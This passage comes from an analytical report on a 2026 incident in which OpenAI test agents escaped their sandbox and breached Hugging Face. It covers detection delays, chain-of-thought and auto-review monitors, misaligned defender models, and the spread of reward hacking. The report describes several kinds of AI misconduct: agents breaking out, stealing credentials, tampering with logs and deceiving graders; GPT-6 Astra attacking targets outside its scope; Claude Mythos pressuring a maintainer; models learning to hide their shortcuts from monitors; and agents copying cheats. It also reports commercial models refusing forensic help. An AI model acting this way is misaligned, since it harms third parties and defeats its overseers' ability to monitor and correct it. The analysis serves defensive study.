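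| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A third alert leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials and contact the company | The two companies connect their investigations |

### How long did Hugging Face take?

Hugging Face did not say when the first signal came when it announced the break-in, so outsiders can only estimate the maximum delay between that signal and containment. OpenAI's records show that the agents first read secrets from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Their last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That makes the maximum delay just under 58 hours. The actual delay was probably shorter,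 because the first signal is likely to have come some time after the agents got in.

Published figures for the length of the attack vary because they measure different things. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face later corrected its wording. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, the date of Hugging Face's announcement.

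The next table shows what a faster response could have prevented.

| Hours after the agents first read secrets | What the agents had done |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Shared stolen company credentials with one another |
| 11.5 | Run their own commands on a production server |
| 18–19 | Gained administrator access to internal clusters |
| 44 | Copied private source code |
| 58 | Taken their last recovered action |

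The first theft of credentials took 26 minutes, which was too fast for almost any human team to stop. But if an alert had gone out when the agents first ran commands, at 16:07 on Saturday, and someone had cut them off an hour later, they would still have been more than five hours away from administrator access. The source code would probably have been safe. The agents took about 7,700 of the campaign's 17,600 recovered actions that Saturday, an average of more than five a minute.

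Hugging Face says that its software used a language model to sort through security telemetry, and that correlating the resulting signals exposed the break-in. Tech Trenches reports that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. According to noze, several layers of security software produced signals, but the alert's severity stayed too low and nobody saw the whole picture during the attack. These two accounts differ on how much the software had pieced together, but in both, warning signs didn't reach the right people in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

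It's also hard to say how much the language model contributed. Other tools detected parts of the intrusion, and a good analyst might have connected those parts on Monday morning without the model. To find out, Hugging Face would have to run the same telemetry through its older tools alone and see when, if ever, they exposed the attack.

The agents' many failed attempts both helped and hindered the defenders. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 attempts to reach stored credentials and keys, which a data-processing server has little reason to make. But Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, adds that each early probe looked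 too minor to be escalated. Lee helped write a post-mortem of the incident, and the Hugging Face team reviewed it.

Lee recommends decoys, and one might have helped here. At 09:41 on 10 July, OpenAI's agents found the 14 exposed credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. They tested the credentials to see what access each one gave. If Hugging Face had planted a fake credential among them, it would very likely have received an alert about 19 hours before the agents entered its production systems. But ordinary thieves also try exposed credentials, so staff might have dismissed the alert as routine.

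### Reconstructing the attack

After Hugging Face learned of the intrusion, its responders used AI agents to find out what the attacking agents had taken. The responders' agents analyzed the record of more than 17,000 events, rebuilt the timeline and listed the affected credentials. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Much of the attackers' data was encoded, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The responders found the rest after working out, with AI's help, how to decode the data.

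The investigators were also lucky in their evidence. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that while stopping the attack, staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer that the agents had been using as a base (summary quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Most victims of an outside attacker have only their own records, and an AI investigator would reconstruct much less from those.

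It is less clear how accurate the reconstruction was. Hugging Face says its analysis separated real damage from decoy activity. But according to Lee, the agents had scattered test code indistinguishable from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The two companies' timelines also differ in places. Hugging Face has the agents running commands on the outside computer by 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first such command at 08:30. OpenAI's records broadly confirm what happened inside Hugging Face, and the differences don't change the overall story. But they suggest that investigators should treat an AI-built timeline as a draft until someone has compared it with independent records.

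### When the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. This meant sending large amounts of real attack code to the providers, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Tech Trenches and noze name the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

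Jajodia and colleagues had gotten similar refusals from GPT-5 in their tests on training material, but this time the victim of a real attack needed the help. OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test, so for a few days the attacking agents worked under looser restrictions than the people investigating them.

The refusals are a nuisance, but a provider can't simply drop them, because it has no proof of who is asking it to decode malicious software. If it helped everyone who claimed to be responding to an attack, attackers would make the same claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen restrictions for security professionals they have vetted. This is reasonable for organisations that apply in advance, but a company that discovers the refusals on the day of a break-in may have to wait for approval.

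Lee advises security teams to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one. This is good advice, but it is easier for some organisations to follow than for others. Tech Trenches points out that Hugging Face's business is distributing AI models, and that it has the hardware and engineers to run a large one at short notice. A hospital with two security staff lacks those resources and would probably need a contractor or a public agency to keep such a model ready.

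The triage system had already flagged the intrusion, so the refusals slowed the investigation but not the detection. They would do more harm if a company used a hosted model for triage, because the model might refuse to process the most alarming logs.

### What happened to OpenAI's alerts?

OpenAI's first two alerts were correct, and staff investigated both. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

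Their decision looks bad now, but it is understandable. ExploitGym tests hacking, so hacking is normal there, and a responder can't tell from a tool that flags unusual behaviour whether the behaviour is allowed. This is part of what Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. OpenAI needed a rule to stop any agent that left its assigned machines, whatever the purpose of the test, and it is now writing rules of this kind.

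The second alert, on 5 July, came because the agents had used the package server so heavily that it stopped working. Staff then found that agents had taken control of the server, so they took it offline, replaced it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported that flaw to the software's developer. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It had fixed one flaw, but the agents still had the same aims and abilities. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

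OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet an internal team had seen agents using one in May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June. OpenAI's staff had trouble connecting separate warnings, much as Hugging Face's software did.

None of OpenAI's alerts came from the attack on Hugging Face itself. The third alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned unusual account activity on OpenAI's own package server. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Attackers with these credentials might try to stop the tool from detecting their activity, although OpenAI does not report that these agents did so.

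While investigating this alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The companies had been in touch three days earlier about whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data, and they might have made the connection sooner if they had exchanged technical evidence then. Mittelsteadt and colleagues' proposed exchange for reports about agents would be useful in cases like this, where each company holds part of the evidence.

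### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have caught the agents?

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring mainly covered internal coding agents and not research tests. OpenAI has since greatly expanded the monitoring, and claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

There are good reasons to believe that the monitor would have sent a page. The agents were back on the internet more than three days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the monitor would have had about two days to notice them and still meet the claim. The agents were also open in their reasoning. Axios quotes one agent that discovered it had more access than it expected: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN? We can read config/users!" OpenAI says the models were equally explicit when they planned to deceive the automated graders.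 Some tried to tamper with their logs, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors would read.

The number of agents also favours the monitor. Suppose that 100 agents misbehaved in those two days and that the monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each one. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one alert would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

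A monitor that misinterprets one agent's reasoning might misinterpret many others' in the same way, so the real probability of detection would be lower. Still, a monitor doesn't have to be very good to detect a large group of agents that isn't trying to hide.

The claim is weaker as evidence of how well the system will work in future. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, and says hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. Testing a detector on the attack that prompted its design is a form of the data snooping that Arp and colleagues found in most of the security papers they reviewed. OpenAI also doesn't report how it reached the claim or the system's false alarm rate, and without that rate, readers can't tell whether the system would catch such agents only by alerting staff too often to be useful.

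Anthropic's test runs give a rough idea of how rare real intrusions are. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of them and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and compromised a real organisation. If a monitor caught all three and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, about 18% of its alerts would be correct.

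A company may well want alerts about lesser, more common misconduct too. But OpenAI says that cheating is a constant problem in training, that most of it is looking up answers, and that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. The monitor therefore has to rate how serious each case is, because staff will soon ignore it if it pages them about every shortcut.

Even if a correct alert had paged staff at 3 a.m. on 10 July, someone would still have had to act on it. OpenAI's responders had already investigated two correct alerts without permanently ending the agents' access, so the new rules may matter more than the new monitor. Staff who receive the most serious alerts can now end an experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody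 answers. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June, the scan might have led responders to pause the test without any chain-of-thought monitoring, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

OpenAI makes a similar claim for "auto-review", a tool that has another model check risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging because the tool can block an action even when nobody is awake to respond, but OpenAI again doesn't report how many harmless actions it would have blocked.

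A better test of either system would mix runs that nobody had examined with staged misconduct that the system's designers had not seen. If OpenAI published the share of staged cases caught and the number of false alarms that paged staff each week, outsiders could judge whether the staff could keep up with the alerts.

### Who noticed in other cases?

Other intrusions show how unusual Hugging Face was in finding the agents itself. The last row is a campaign that people directed.

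| Case | Who noticed | How | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Language-model triage of telemetry | At most 58 hours until staff cut the agents off |
| The same intrusion, seen from OpenAI | OpenAI | Stolen credentials found while investigating another alert | 9 days |
| Forged administrator access to OpenAI's package server, 13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Security tool flagged unusual account activity | 6 days |
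| A user's account at an unnamed storage service, from 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | The same investigation | About 10 days |
| Agents' use of Hugging Face accounts, May 2026 | Investigators | Review of records after the July break-in | About 8 weeks or more |
| Three organisations compromised in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic; two of the victims had not noticed | Search of 141,006 test runs | After the tests had ended |
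| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Monitoring of customers' use of Claude | While the campaign was under way |

The operator's records usually revealed the agents' break-ins, but often only when someone went back to search them. This suggests that many of the signs were visible earlier and nobody was looking. It also means that companies can find past intrusions cheaply by running new monitors over old logs. Anthropic's search found two break-ins this way that the victims might otherwise never have learned about.

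The table can't show how often detection fails, because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That number is a minimum, and it will grow as companies search more carefully, even if the agents behave no worse.

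In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A developer who relied on these answers would have expected the model to behave well, so this case supports monitoring what agents do instead of only questioning them.

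GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the 2025 Claude Code campaign described earlier, in which people chose the targets and approved important steps. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it was already checking how customers used its models. In July 2026, OpenAI could see at least as much of what its own agents were doing, including their reasoning, but it had aimed most of its monitoring elsewhere and watched its own research less closely than its customers. A provider's access to this information only helps with the activity it monitors.

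The two cases also called for different kinds of containment. Anthropic could ban the accounts it had identified, which cut the attackers off from Claude unless they opened new ones. OpenAI had no attacker's account to close, so it had to stop the tests, halt training of the research model and its derivatives, and lock away the weights. By 23 July it had reports that everything using that family of models had been shut down, but it then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

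## Can the defending AI itself be trusted?

An organisation can reasonably rely on a defending AI if people or simple software can check its work and undo its mistakes. Nobody yet has good evidence that a highly capable model would use extensive powers as intended without such checks. In recent tests, AI monitors missed much of the misconduct by similar models, and misconduct sometimes spread between agents even after a monitor had caught it.

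### The circularity objection

The plan looks circular because it uses aligned AI to protect people from misaligned AI. Developers who could reliably build aligned AI would need much less protection, and if they can't, the defender may be misaligned too.

This objection is weaker when different people build the attacker and the defender. A careful company's AI could help protect everyone from a careless company's AI, or from a model that a criminal has retrained. The objection is much harder to answer when a developer needs protection from its own models, because whatever went wrong in training the agents may also have gone wrong in training the monitor.

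*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, made a similar argument about training. At the time, most plans for aligning an advanced AI relied on helper models to give it feedback or check its behaviour. FAR.AI expected the helpers to have weaknesses that the main model could exploit. It rated the danger high where the main model learns from the helper's scores, because training rewards whatever fools the helper. It rated the danger lower for tools that only inspect a model, though some of the danger returns if developers use the results to decide how to continue training. These ratings were subjective, but the distinction is useful because a company can choose whether to train its models against their monitors.

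### How much power does the defender need?

A common reply is that a defending AI needs little autonomy. This is true of the substation detector described earlier, which can only raise alerts. The reply is weaker for an AI that investigates incidents, since staff may act on a false report from it. An AI that can shut down machines by itself needs a basis for trust other than limited autonomy.

Suppose that letting an AI isolate machines without approval saves *B* a year by stopping attacks sooner. If *q* is the yearly chance that the AI misuses this power and *D* is the damage it would do, granting the power pays on average only if

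*q* < *B* / *D*.

For an online shop, *B* might be $1 million and *D* $20 million, so the shop could accept a risk of up to 5% a year. For an electricity grid, *B* might be $10 million and *D* $20 billion, which lowers the limit to 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit from experience alone, the grid company would need about 6,000 trouble-free years of operation across similar systems, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

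### A misaligned defender

Some defensive work requires hacking skill, and models with this skill don't always stay within their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security work before its release, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope, planting malicious code in software other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

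According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the attacks became much rarer but did not stop when the institute stated that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and the model may have recognised the simulation, so these percentages don't predict its behaviour in real use. But they suggest that a company shouldn't expect a more capable security model to be more obedient.

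Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

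The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Even so, its reasoning raises a problem for anyone who wants to use such models as defenders, because limited ability becomes a weaker reason for trust as models improve, and a defender may have to be about as capable as the attacker. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may have found mistakes, but its approval would provide little assurance if it were misaligned.

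### Shared flaws

Models from the same developer learn from similar data by similar methods, so a monitor may overlook a related model's misbehavior. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Perhaps the monitor accepted plausible excuses in the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records.

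The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. This result is consistent with that, but a monitor from another developer might have missed just as many violations. Exame also mentions tests in which the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed. A sensible precaution is to have the monitor judge the actions alone first, then with the reasoning, and raise an alert if either judgement is unfavourable.

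Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of a second monitor. If each monitor misses a share *m* of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two monitors each miss 19% of attacks, the chance that both miss a given attack is 3.6% if their misses are independent and about 11% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the chance is 19%, and the second monitor adds nothing. A misaligned agent from the same model family as the monitors could make matters worse by choosing actions that look innocent to models like itself.

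### Misleading inputs

An AI investigator has to read file names, emails and code that the attacker may have written. If this material contains instructions, the investigator might follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Models that read no text can also be vulnerable to crafted inputs. FAR.AI trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Training the attacking program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 35% chance that researchers would never solve this general weakness.

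Defences have improved since then. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported that the time experts took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. On a prompt injection benchmark, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and none against the later Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

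But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%. Even if 1,000 attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. Attackers who study a particular system may also succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers got past ChatGPT Agent's protections about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model. A company should therefore limit what an AI can do after it has read material from an attacker.

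### Training that hides the evidence

A model can also learn to get past a monitor during training, without any attacker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

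*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run.

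Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 in the same number of tasks at the end, a 26% increase. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was cheating more. The run was small, Google didn't use it in any product, and the signs in the solutions are an imperfect measure of cheating. But the result is another reason to check a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

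As the blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, but developers can do this by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the system that assigned rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

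Following the rule may not be enough either. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that favoured something other than the intended task. The models learned to cheat, but their reasoning was still about the intended task. Describing the actual reward in the prompt during training made the reasoning more useful to monitors, by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points depending on the measure.

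Newer models also have more control over what they write. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to alter its reasoning in particular ways, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned their misconduct openly, so a monitor that would have caught them could miss later agents that hide theirs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the number of cases found by the institute's cheating monitor as a minimum, and companies should treat their own monitors' counts the same way.

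### Going along with other AIs

A defender that works alongside other AI agents might copy their misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and software marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

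The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
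| An accepted cheat, with an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code may have shown them how to pass the test. This suggests that a monitor should also remove the cheats it catches from places where other agents will read them, though Vaid did not test this. The warnings worked much better before the software had accepted a cheat, so a slow monitor may be much less effective.

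Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

Models differ considerably in how readily they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company should test the exact model it plans to use. Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and most of them began with a planted cheat. They also tested whether agents copy cheats, not whether a monitor would deliberately cover up for the agents it watches.

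Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 Gemini agents and 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the software that checked proofs, and other agents learned of it through a shared library. Nine agents exploited the flaw, five more did so after initially holding back, and 62 didn't notice it. The other 24 refused to use it, and some of them reported the cheating. Vaid notes that the agents that reported it had no means of stopping it.

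During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that an action was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood Research, which quotes this, suggests that training agents to cooperate may teach them to go along with other agents, even misaligned ones. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so other agents may have influenced them less than it appears. The foundation found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

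### What the remedies cost

Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes control research as looking for ways to use models safely even if they are misaligned. It also reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's agent monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

Monitors from different developers are less likely to share a blind spot. A second provider may also help when the first provider's model refuses a request, as commercial models did when Hugging Face's responders used them. But the second developer may see confidential records. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute to process full chains of thought using only OpenAI's models, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective. More monitors also produce more false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of 10,000 harmless sessions,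 staff may have to investigate up to 200 sessions instead of 100.

**Controls without AI.** A firewall can't be persuaded to ignore an attack, and it won't copy another agent's behaviour. Vaid recommends accepting only agent code that has passed hidden tests. Someone has to write these tests and keep them secret, and strict rules also block some legitimate work. Ordinary software also has flaws, and OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting one in a package server.

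Requiring human approval lets a person ask why an action is necessary and refuse it. If agents make 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them takes ten hours. Reviewers who rush or get tired may approve nearly everything. Replacing reviewers with an automatic reply defeats the purpose of human approval, as GPT-6 Astra's behaviour showed.

Giving the defending AI read-only access to logs, as suggested earlier for AI investigators, limits the damage it can do, whether a failure comes from misalignment, a crafted input or an ordinary mistake. This takes little extra work but slows the response. To cut off Hugging Face's attackers on a Saturday, a read-only defender would have had to wait for someone to answer an alert.

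FAR.AI favoured designs that stay safe when a helper model fails, rather than attempts to make every helper impossible to exploit. Limiting AI models' powers and using controls that don't rely on AI fit this approach best, because both still offer some protection if every AI monitor fails at once.

### Power and surveillance

A perfectly aligned defender could also be dangerous, because it does what its developers and users intend, and they may intend something terrible. A government with an AI that can shut down any rogue system in the country could use it against a newspaper or an opposition party. Better alignment doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if it only makes the AI more obedient, because officials who abuse their power today need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse.

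How much surveillance the defence needs depends largely on where the misaligned AI runs. A company that monitors its own agents reads records of work it assigned, though these also contain employees' messages and customers' data. Finding an escaped model on a private computer might require searching the computers of people who aren't under suspicion. Suppose a country scans 100 million computers, ten of which contain an escaped model. If the scan finds all ten but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others, it flags about 1,000 innocent owners, and only about 1% of its alerts are correct. Monitoring only large data centres would affect far fewer people, but it would miss a model running on smaller machines.

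Buterin prefers making targets harder to attack, which largely avoids this problem because repairing a flaw doesn't require watching anyone. For powers that are still necessary, a country could require several independent bodies to approve each shutdown. This makes abuse harder, but the attack may be over before they agree. A court could instead review shutdowns afterwards, which lets the defender act sooner but offers little protection if it has already done permanent damage.

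## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

AI helps both sides, and nobody has shown which side it helps more. Software defenders could realistically come out ahead eventually, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and a fix can protect every copy. But in 2026, AI found flaws much faster than people fixed them. Defence against biological or political threats may work differently.

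### How the balance shifts

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Military writers often express it as a ratio of costs. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Each balance applies only to a particular goal and kind of conflict, so the same country may be easy to hack but hard to invade.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio often isn't fixed, so doubling both sides' spending can change which side has the advantage. In their example, a wall that covers half a border achieves little because the attacker can go around it, but twice the money pays for a wall along the whole border. They expect that in many conflicts, growing investment by both sides will similarly favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

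They apply this to software with a simple model. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D* at random and fixes them. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
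|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If an AI tool makes attackers and defenders equally better at finding flaws, both move down the table. This helps attackers if the two sides start near the top and defenders if they start past the middle.

The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers and AI systems keep adding. It also assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour the defender.

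A less obvious assumption is that defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only a share *f*, the attacker can use *A* × (1 − *fD*/*N*) flaws. With *f* at one half, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as both sides find more, and reaches 50 when both have found all 100. Finding more flaws therefore begins to favour the defender only if defenders fix more than half of what they find.

### One intrusion and twenty

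Detection gives defenders another chance when a flaw remains. In the earlier example of a 32-step intrusion, a defender with an independent 5% chance of noticing each step notices 81% of attacks. If there are 20 attacks, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is

1 − 0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The defender can still recover. If the chance of noticing each step rose from 5% to 17%, the chance that at least one of the 20 attacks goes unnoticed would fall from 99% to about 5%, because the improvement applies at all 32 steps.

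The steps of a real attack are not independent, so the defender's many chances to detect a long attack can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that half of all attacks use a method the defender's software can't detect, and that the software has a 10% chance of detecting each step of the others. The average is still 5% per step, but the defender now detects only about 48% of attacks instead of 81%.

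Dependence between attacks has the opposite effect. If all 20 attacks were identical and the defender's software responded to each in the same way, it would detect all of them or none. The chance of missing at least one would then be 19%, the same as for a single attack.

### Can defences hold against 100,000 attackers?

A computer worm can attack millions of machines, but it repeats the same method, so a defence that stops it once usually stops it every time. AI agents could make each attempt different. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies how many layers of defence would be needed to compensate when attacks are both numerous and varied.

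As in the earlier four-layer example, suppose that each of *n* layers fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets through is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*.

If each layer fails 43% of the time, ten layers keep the chance that any of five attacks gets through to about 0.1%. Against five million attacks, 27 layers would do at least as well, so defenders can offset a millionfold increase in attacks with less than three times as many layers.

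That calculation assumes that attackers never learn. Lohn also considers attackers who keep trying until they break a layer and can then pass it whenever they like. Here *p* is the chance that one attempt breaks a layer, and the attacker needs about *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts to break them all. If the defender misses each attempt with probability *u*, the attacker gets through unnoticed with probability

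*u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

In Lohn's example, a defender has 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break. The defender detects 5% of attempts. An attacker who breaks every layer makes about 285 failed attempts, and the chance that none of them is detected is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is still below 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces the chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds to about one in 100 million.

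The same sensitivity can also hurt the defender. If the detection rate were 2.5% instead of 5%, about 73 of the 100,000 attackers would be expected to succeed, so a breach would be almost certain. A company rarely knows its detection rate precisely enough to tell these two rates apart, and an AI attacker that learned to be somewhat harder to detect could halve the rate.

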